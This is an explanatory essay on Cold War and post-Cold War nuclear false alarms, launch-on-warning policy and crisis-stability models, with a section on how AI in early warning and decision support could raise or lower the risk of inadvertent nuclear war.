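# Nuclear near misses and the effect of AI on crisis stability

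## Nuclear alerts, decision time and crisis stability

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for attacks on the continent, falsely indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Six minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

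This was a nuclear near miss, an event in which error, misperception or failed communication moved a state closer to using nuclear weapons, but none were used. Nuclear-armed states have had a number of near misses since 1945. Judging how dangerous they were, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would make future ones rarer or worse, requires knowing how a warning reaches a head of state, how many minutes the head of state then has to decide, and why a frightened government might see a reason to fire first.

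### From warning to launch order

Early warning means the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect and assess a possible missile attack. This section describes the American warning sequence because it is much better documented than the Russian or Chinese ones. The sequence starts with the launch of a land-based missile from Russia, which would take a little under half an hour to reach the United States.

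In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and persistent critic of rapid launch, describes the steps minute by minute. In his account, an infrared satellite detects a rising missile's hot plume about one minute after launch and sends the data to several command centres at once. By the fourth minute, duty teams at NORAD and at US Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that runs the nuclear forces, must state how confident they are that missiles are heading for North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a conference call. Around the ninth minute, the head of Strategic Command takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia. Ground radars detect the missiles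 in mid-flight between the tenth and fifteenth minutes.

The president has until roughly minute 17 to choose, then tells the Pentagon's war room the decision and uses a set of codes to prove his or her identity. The war room sends out a launch order about half the length of a tweet, which the crews check against their own codes. The land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Russian warheads begin to explode at about minute 27.

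That gives the president seven or eight minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites a similar estimate of less than ten minutes.

Missiles fired from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time, as the Congressional Research Service also notes. On Blair's timings, nine minutes pass before the president's briefing and at least five between the decision and the first launch, so a fifteen-minute flight would leave about one minute for the decision. This estimate is rough, and crews would no doubt hurry, but it shows why planners worry more about an attack on the national leadership than an attack on the silos.

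*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, argues that the process loops back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, rather than moving steadily toward a launch. A launch is one possible outcome, not the expected one. In its account, analysts weigh a warning against the state of international relations, and two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must both report the attack. Officers then hold a conference, often without the president. The study is surely right that most nuclear crises would allow hours or days. But it accepts that the conference system must also let a president decide within minutes if a very large attack seems to be coming, and a false warning imitates that situation.

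### Launch on warning

This deadline comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Officials also use the term "launch under attack", and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms the same way during the Cold War.

States keep the option of launching before incoming warheads land because their silo-based missiles are vulnerable. These missiles sit at known locations and cannot be recalled after launch, whereas submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off and later turn back. A government that waits for the first explosions may lose much of its land-based force, and perhaps also the means of sending orders to its remaining forces.

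The more interesting argument for launch on warning is that it could deter an attack. Officials made this argument in declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. Harold Brown, who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that an ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet strike on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, since the warheads might hit empty silos. Frank Perez, an intelligence official at the State Department, reasoned the same way but said he was not advocating the policy. On this view, the option is useful even if no president would ever take it, as long as the other side cannot be sure of that. A directive signed by Ronald Reagan made this approach official. Under it, the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave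 Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it might do.

The critics were often insiders too. In 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, wrote that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack, and that the American missiles would mostly hit "empty Soviet silos" anyway. Paul Nitze, a hawk, said the practice was "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Eisenhower's planners had already noted another difficulty, which was that a president can recall a bomber but not a missile.

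Much of the quarrel was about how often the sensors err. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst reported that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, while a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas were less worried, and judged the chance that two different warning systems would raise matching false alarms at the same moment to be "infinitesimal". Their judgment is sound if the systems fail independently, but less so if the fault is in the computers that combine their reports. Such a fault caused the 1979 alarm, when a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the warning system. The crews found the mistake because the satellites had detected nothing.

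George W. Bush and Barack Obama both shared some of the critics' concerns, but neither changed the posture. As a candidate, Bush said that so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of accidental or unauthorised launch, and Obama asked for a smaller role for launch under attack. Chambers and colleagues advised against giving up prompt launch because adversaries would notice. They rated the chance of a massive launch when there was no real threat as "extremely low".

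The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the country can launch during an attack but does not depend on doing so, and that planners should keep reducing any pressure to do it. US land-based missiles nevertheless remain on daily alert. That wording may change because the Pentagon is rewriting the guidance to put more weight on limited nuclear strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Vladimir Putin's remarks in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia plans to retaliate on warning of an attack. China appears to be moving the same way. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) finds better evidence of this change in China's sensors and chain of command than in its growing number of warheads. If so, three large arsenals will soon depend on the quality of their countries'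 early warning.

### Near misses, accidents, threats and inadvertent war

People confuse several other kinds of nuclear danger with near misses. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The crash set off some of the steps that arm such a weapon, and a single switch in the "safe" position kept one of the bombs from exploding, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). This was a weapon accident, because the danger came from the hardware and nobody came closer to ordering a nuclear strike. An accident can become a near miss if someone misreads it as an attack. A 1959 study at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, warned that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

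An unauthorised launch is one that a crew or commander carries out without an order from the national leader. Preventing it is half the job of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order, direct or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the requirement as "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders a launch, and must never go off without that order or by accident. These demands conflict, because every extra lock that stops a rogue officer can also jam when the order is real. An unauthorised launch would itself be nuclear use, but an episode counts as a near miss when a crew comes close to such a launch because it has lost contact or misunderstood its situation.

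A deliberate nuclear threat is a signal, a statement or act meant to tell an adversary what one will or will not do. The Department of Defense, for example, writes of Russia's willingness to "brandish nuclear weapons" as a shield for other aggression. Such threats raise the danger on purpose rather than by mistake, so they count as near misses only if the other side misreads them and moves towards using nuclear weapons.

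The same distinction applies to the wars that might follow. In a chosen war, a leader sets out to fight because he or she prefers war to the alternatives. The first unified American war plan, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, included options for striking before the Soviet Union did. After a briefing on what the Soviet reply would do to the United States, John F. Kennedy said that pre-emption was "not possible for us". An inadvertent war results from misperception, accident or loss of control, and no leader sets out to start it. A president who retaliates against a false warning gives the order deliberately, but the war is still inadvertent because the president is responding to an attack that never happened.

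War can also start without a false alarm. Two governments that would both prefer peace might still attack because each believes the other is about to.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Air Force, asked whether mutual fear could lead rational people to attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier", in which one side fears the other, the other knows this and fears what the first may do, and the first knows that too. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first, even when each fears attack.

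A simple version needs only three numbers. Let striking first cost a government F, since the enemy will still hit back with whatever survives. Let being struck first cost it S, which is normally more. Peace costs nothing. Let p be the chance, as this government sees it, that the other side is about to strike. Then:

- striking costs F;
- waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs p × S;
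- striking looks cheaper when F is less than p × S, that is, when p is greater than F/S.

With F = 80 and S = 100, the threshold is 80%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% expects to lose 50 by waiting and 80 by striking, so it waits. At 90%, it expects to lose 90 by waiting and still 80 by striking, so it has reason to strike even if it neither hates the other side nor wants anything from it.

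*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) gives a fuller version of this threshold, called the "critical risk", which includes the losses a government suffers even without nuclear war. If those losses are C, the threshold becomes (F − C)/(S − C). Suppose a government is losing a conventional war and C is already 50. With the same F and S, its threshold drops from 80% to 60%. This is one reason why the same radar fault is more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet period.

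Ellsberg also showed how a sensible-looking weapon can do harm. Missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe add a good deal to an American first strike, but a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them. For Moscow, S rises and F hardly changes. If S rises from 100 to 160 while F stays at 80, the Soviet threshold falls to 50%. Moscow may also suspect that weapons useful mainly for striking first are there for that purpose, which raises p as well. Submarines have the opposite effect. They survive a first strike, so attacking them gains little, F comes close to S, and the threshold approaches certainty.

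Ellsberg thought the multiplier has the largest effect when both thresholds are low. For example, two governments might each be willing to strike once they put the chance of an attack by the other at 10%. If a mishap raises one government's estimate from 2% to 8%, the other sees that it is now close to striking and raises its own estimate. The first government expects this and raises its estimate again. If both thresholds were 80%, the alarm would probably subside.

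The model leaves out a great deal, as Ellsberg acknowledged when he called his framework a machine for asking useful questions, not for providing answers. F and S are guesses about catastrophes that nobody has lived through. Leaders may act on impulse, or subordinates may act without their orders. The choice between striking and waiting also omits most of what governments do in a crisis, such as backing down, calling the other side, using only a few weapons, or waiting a few more minutes for radar data.

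The model also does not explain where p comes from. Much of it comes from warning systems, which can make two kinds of error. Schelling's example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is a system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, reducing one generally increases the other.

The most important omission here is launch on warning, which adds a third move, firing once an attack seems to be in the air. If a rival can do this, a first strike no longer catches its missiles in their silos, so F rises towards S and the threshold rises too. This is Brown's argument in symbols, and it is a good one as long as the sensors are right. When they are wrong, p can jump from almost zero to near certainty in a few minutes, even in a government that had no thought of striking first. Launch on warning therefore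 makes a deliberate attack less tempting but a mistaken one easier. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling preferred forces that do not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning comes in.

### Where AI could enter

AI could increase or decrease the belief p, the ratio F/S and the time a leader has to think.

AI could raise or lower p. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. If it works, fewer faults will reach a commander as possible attacks. But Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that software may lack. A confident wrong answer would also move p. F/S would fall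 if AI could track the submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding. Decision time could also rise or fall, because software that combines sensor reports faster leaves more minutes for thought unless commanders use the time saved to fire sooner.

How much this matters depends on the AI's role. An AI that makes decisions would itself order the use of weapons or release them. A decision-support system advises a person who decides, by sorting information, assessing threats or proposing options. Other AI only processes data, for example by cleaning up a radar signal or spotting a faulty sensor, without recommending what to do. Governments and their critics mostly argue about AI that makes decisions. The official American position on such AI is that a human stays "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person authorises the action.

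The distinction between processing and advising is less clear than it looks. A filter that drops a track as false applies a judgment about p before any officer sees the screen, even though it advises nobody. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, then makes people less likely to check the result. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries most about AI influence that bypasses the nuclear system. For example, a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and can advise) might help draft an ordinary intelligence assessment. That assessment feeds into another one, and a president may never learn that AI shaped it.

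Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or its formal decision procedures. This is slightly at odds with testimony he quotes from the head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. By one estimate the American network consists of some 250 separate systems, and the Pentagon is replacing many of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These replacements are an opportunity to introduce AI. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

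## False warnings of attack

During the Cold War, American duty officers regularly assessed sensor readings that turned out to be harmless. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, they held 3,850 "missile display conferences", or about seven a day. These were telephone meetings about something a sensor had picked up. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated that summer's false alarms, classed 3,703 of the conferences as routine. For example, a satellite had detected a harmless source of heat, or technicians had repositioned a sensor. The other 147, about two a week, were held to assess a possible threat to North America.

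If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these in the same period. A missile attack conference would have added the president, and nobody had ever called one.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with ambiguous tracks. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called William Odom, the White House military aide who had doubted launch on warning. One of three West Coast radars showed, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile about to land off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy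 Carter's national security adviser, that under the rules the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed.

Hart and Goldwater attributed that alarm to a falling rocket body. But two days after the alarm, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) had already reported that this explanation was looking less probable. The warning on 15 March 1980 came from real missiles, which Soviet crews had fired for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences followed computer faults that falsely indicated much larger attacks.

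### The moon and the sun, 1960 and 1967

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a mass missile attack from the Soviet Union. It had detected "echoes from the moon", according to an official history made public in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The equipment calculated distance by timing each echo from the latest pulse, so the moon, a quarter of a million miles away, looked like an object a few thousand miles away. NORAD's officers rejected the warning within minutes, partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. Engineers then altered the system to screen out such echoes.

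On 23 May 1967, the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that watched for Soviet missiles all suffered severe interference at once. American commanders knew that an attacker might jam them before striking, and began preparing additional nuclear-armed aircraft for take-off. The Air Force's solar forecasters, a fairly new service, then told NORAD that a large solar flare was flooding the radars with radio noise. Delores Knipp, a space-weather researcher, and her colleagues reconstructed the episode in 2016 and concluded that the forecasters' information probably arrived just in time to keep the aircraft on the ground. Afterwards, the Air Force put more effort into monitoring the sun.

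### Test data on the live system, 9 November 1979

The 1979 false alarm came from a test scenario that engineers were using to try out NORAD's new computers. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, data from the scenario entered the operational system for three minutes. The computers automatically passed it on to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to two Pentagon command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

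Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the event to Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded to his superiors in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites had detected nothing and that the coastal radars, which were working normally, had found none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. The officers could see this because satellites and radars sent some of their data directly to the command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. Brown wrote that the threat conference had dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD took eight minutes to formally assess that no attack was under way.

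Accounts disagree about what the forces did during the alarm. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, report that missile crews were also on high alert and bomber crews were in their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but his account is probably right. He wrote it within two weeks of the event, and when bomber crews did start their engines the following June, he told Carter so.

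After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although the press blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the failure, it got a $16 million test centre away from its headquarters, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

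The Soviet government learned of the alarm from American newspapers, if not earlier. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter on 14 November that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The US government replied three weeks later, through a mid-level official, that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting, and wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brezhnev's worry was reasonable, because when a false warning makes one side's aircraft take off to survive an attack, the other side may think they are preparing to attack.

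### A failing chip, June 1980

The next fault was in the hardware. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 28 May 1980 a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared these messages for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The first burst lasted six seconds. It put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen and 9,000 on the screen at the Pentagon's alternate command post, Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Officers recognised this as an error and took no action.

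At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon rose to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the screen was clear because its data took a different route. In less than two minutes, SAC still ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. It routinely did this even on doubtful data, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

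By then the officers had worked out that the data were false. They told Hart and Goldwater they had done so within minutes of the first warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence an attack would produce, and each command post was seeing a different attack.

The precautions took longer to stop. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. Convening a threat assessment conference had also triggered the launch procedure for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat and stayed in the air for several hours. The Pentagon closed the conference 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

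NORAD's engineers tried to find the fault by running the system exactly as it had run that night. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the fault recurred, and false attacks again appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. A program change meant to catch a repeat of the error failed to catch it. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. GAO later listed this as another threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day, and Brown's account are better evidence, and both put the conference one level lower.

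Brown wrote to Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". The remedies went well beyond the chip:

- NORAD changed its line-test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and added checks for errors in what it sent.
- Its officers got a display of the messages going out to other command posts, which they had never been able to see.
- An open telephone line let the command posts compare their screens at once.
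- The Joint Chiefs ordered that forces should not move in response to computer-generated warnings unless a sensor's own data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

In July Brown told Carter that technicians could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown also warned him to expect another false alert from an unrelated malfunction. False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

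Officials disagreed sharply about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data at every step. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought the failures came mainly from the design of the command system, and that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were avoiding that lesson. He also argued that officers might have gone further in their response if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. If he is right, the outcome may have depended partly on luck.

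### The date of Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's White House staff and later ran the CIA. In Gates's account, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski, who knows that Carter will have between three and seven minutes to decide, asks for confirmation and tells Odom to make sure SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls back and raises the number to 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he plans to call Carter, Odom calls again to say that the other warning systems show no missiles.

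Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. But the November alarm was at about 10:50 a.m. Washington time. Some later accounts change the time to match the story. UPI (2019), for example, says NORAD's analysts were looking at their monitors at 3 a.m. that day. WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe* reports that Brzezinski himself gave the date as 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview, but there is no known alarm on that date.

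The night of 3 June 1980 fits much better, and Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, dates the call to that night. The hour is right, and the jump from about 250 missiles to 2,200 resembles SAC's jump from 200 to 2,020. Gates, who heard the story second-hand, probably attributed the June call to the November cause. Some doubt remains because Brown's account of that night does not include a call to Brzezinski.

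### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

The Soviet Union's best-documented false warning came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Relations with the United States were very poor. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board on 1 September, and the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, another scare of that autumn, was six weeks away. At Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov led the shift monitoring a new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American land-based missile, then of four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

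Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. After about five minutes, by his own recollection, he reported a false alarm. He explained his reasons to the *Washington Post* in 1999 and in many later interviews. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles could do little damage. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it. The specialists watching the satellite's optical picture could not see a rising missile. Soviet ground radars had found nothing either, but this was weak evidence at first because they could not see beyond the horizon and would have detected the missiles only some minutes later. Petrov admitted that he was partly guessing. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions, and he doubted that the career soldiers on the other shifts would have made the same report.

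Sunlight reflected off high clouds caused the false alarm. Soviet designers had placed the satellites to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile's hot plume would appear against black space. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile field lined up so that the reflected light reached the sensor. Engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the data with data from a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

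How much depended on Petrov is disputed. He could not launch anything, and his report would have gone up a chain of command to the General Staff and the political leadership. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data, since radars and intelligence would have had to confirm the warning. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has written much of the history of Russia's early warning system, also doubts that Soviet commanders would have launched on satellite data alone. Blair, however, believed that the whole Soviet system was expecting an attack in 1983 and was ready to retaliate quickly.

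The sceptics have the stronger case about procedure. If the leadership had waited for the radars, it would have seen that there were no missiles, with some minutes left before the supposed impact. Blair's argument is about whether frightened leaders would have waited. If Petrov had reported that the attack was real, his report would have used up part of that time and made waiting harder to defend. He therefore removed a serious danger, but he alone prevented a nuclear war only if every check above him would have failed.

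### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

A real rocket caused the 1995 alarm in Russia. Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected a fast object rising from the Norwegian Sea area. The rocket was larger than those Norway usually fired and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres, and early in its flight it resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Russian officers had long feared that a war might begin with one such missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars before the main attack.

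Norway had given notice of the rocket launch weeks earlier. The message reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it to the radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. By the usual account, officers activated his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for authorising a nuclear launch, and he conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Within several minutes the radar track showed the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

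Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered this one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. The alarm reached a president while the Russian armed forces were in decay, and the flight time left very little room for delay, which supports his view. Podvig and Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, are much less alarmed. They argue that the warning system worked as intended, since the crews tracked an unidentified rocket, informed their superiors and established that it was harmless. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to publicize his control of the nuclear forces.

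The sceptical reading seems closer to the evidence. There was no political crisis, and there is no public evidence that Russia prepared its missiles for launch. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who studied Russian early warning at MIT, noted that Russia could also check its satellites, which would have shown a launch from the American missile fields. Russia and Norway improved their notification procedures afterwards. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing launch data, but they never opened it.

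### Why the same fault is worse in a crisis

Officers made most of these judgments when an attack seemed very unlikely. This matters because the chance that a warning is real depends on how likely an attack was before it came. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false warning on 1 in every 1,000 occasions when there is no attack.

In a quiet period, let the prior chance of attack be 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such occasions:

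- there are 100 attacks, and the system detects 99 of them;
- there are about 10,000 false warnings;
- 99 of the roughly 10,100 warnings are therefore real, or about 1%.

In a severe crisis, let the prior chance be 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such occasions:

- there are again 100 attacks, and the system detects 99 of them;
- there are about 10 false warnings among the other 9,900 occasions;
- 99 of the roughly 109 warnings are therefore real, or about 91%.

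For a prior chance p, the chance that a warning is real is 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)). With the same sensors and software, an officer who sees the warning should assume a fault in the quiet period and an attack during the crisis. In the earlier example of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, a government would strike once it put the chance of attack at 80%. Such a government would ignore the first warning and act on the second, without panicking or making any error in reasoning.

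In practice, leaders have to guess the prior probability of an attack, and frightened leaders may guess too high. A crisis may also increase the number of false warnings, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and test missiles, which creates more activity that sensors can mistake for an attack.

### Independent sensors and political context

A second sensor can undo most of this effect. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and fails for unrelated reasons. If it detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100, because it would miss only 1 attack in 100. In the crisis example, the chance that the warning is real drops from 91% to about 9%. If the second sensor confirms the warning in the quiet period, the chance rises from 1% to about 91%. This is why the American procedure is to look for a report from both satellites and radar.

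The calculation only works if the failures are unrelated. In November 1979, displays at four command posts showed a Soviet attack, which made a local fault look unlikely, but all four displays were fed by NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. In 1967, three radars thousands of kilometres apart failed at the same time because the sun interfered with all of them. Petrov was in the weakest position because the satellites were his only source until any missiles came within radar range.

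Petrov filled the gap with political and military context, as NORAD's officers had done in 1960 when they considered where Khrushchev was. Context is useful because a faulty chip or a reflection from a cloud does not affect it, but it consists of beliefs about the adversary, which can be wrong. Petrov was reassured because five missiles were too few for a first strike, whereas the Russian officers who watched the Norwegian rocket were alarmed by just one, because they had a different theory of how an American attack would begin. Context is also least reassuring in a crisis. Wright attributes some of the scepticism of November 1979 to fairly low tension, which rose sharply weeks later when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In June 1980, with relations far worse, the officers still rejected the warning within minutes because they could see the sensors' own data.

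But checking takes time, and crews who have seen many false alarms may be slow to believe a real one. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion in the command posts after the officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the error.

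## Misread intentions in 1973 and 1983

Besides reacting to false warnings of missiles that don't exist, governments can misjudge what the other side means to do with real forces, such as armed aircraft on a runway. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who did most to develop the idea of misperception, defined it in *War and Misperception* (1988) to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and mistaken guesses about how others will react. The scares of 1973 and 1983 mainly involved wrong inferences. A second radar is little help against this kind of error, because an aircraft loaded for a first strike looks much like one loaded for retaliation.

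Misperceptions can reinforce each other, in what Jervis called a spiral. Suppose a government fears an attack and spreads its bombers over more airfields so that a strike would destroy fewer of them. Its rival has no plan to attack and assumes everyone knows this, so when it sees the bombers move, self-defence seems an unlikely reason. It concludes that the bombers are preparing to strike and puts its own forces on alert. The first government takes that alert as proof that it was right to worry. In Schelling's terms, each precaution raises the other side's estimate of p, the chance of an attack, although both governments only want to protect themselves.

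Jervis did not think every conflict was a spiral. A state that really wants to expand, as Germany did in the 1930s, may take restraint for weakness and push harder. In a crisis, the same facts often fit both a spiral, which calls for reassurance, and an aggressor, which calls for firmness.

### RYAN and its computer model

In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", though some documents call it VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise". Much of what is known about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board's staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government released most of the text in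 2015.

The computer model came first. By the Board's account, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of data on military, political and economic strength, reportedly the kinds of factor that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program gave American power a fixed value of 100 and scored Soviet power against it:

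- at 70, the Soviet Union had a desirable margin of safety;
- at 60, it was safe against an American first strike;
- below 40, it was dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

By 1984 the score was 45. The KGB reportedly sent the results every month to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. The declassified text mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words before that clause, so it could be a plan, a prediction or one informant's opinion. The Board found no sign that anyone had linked the model to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

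The score measured strength and did not directly measure American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, so a weakening Soviet economy could make war seem more likely even if American intentions had not changed. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

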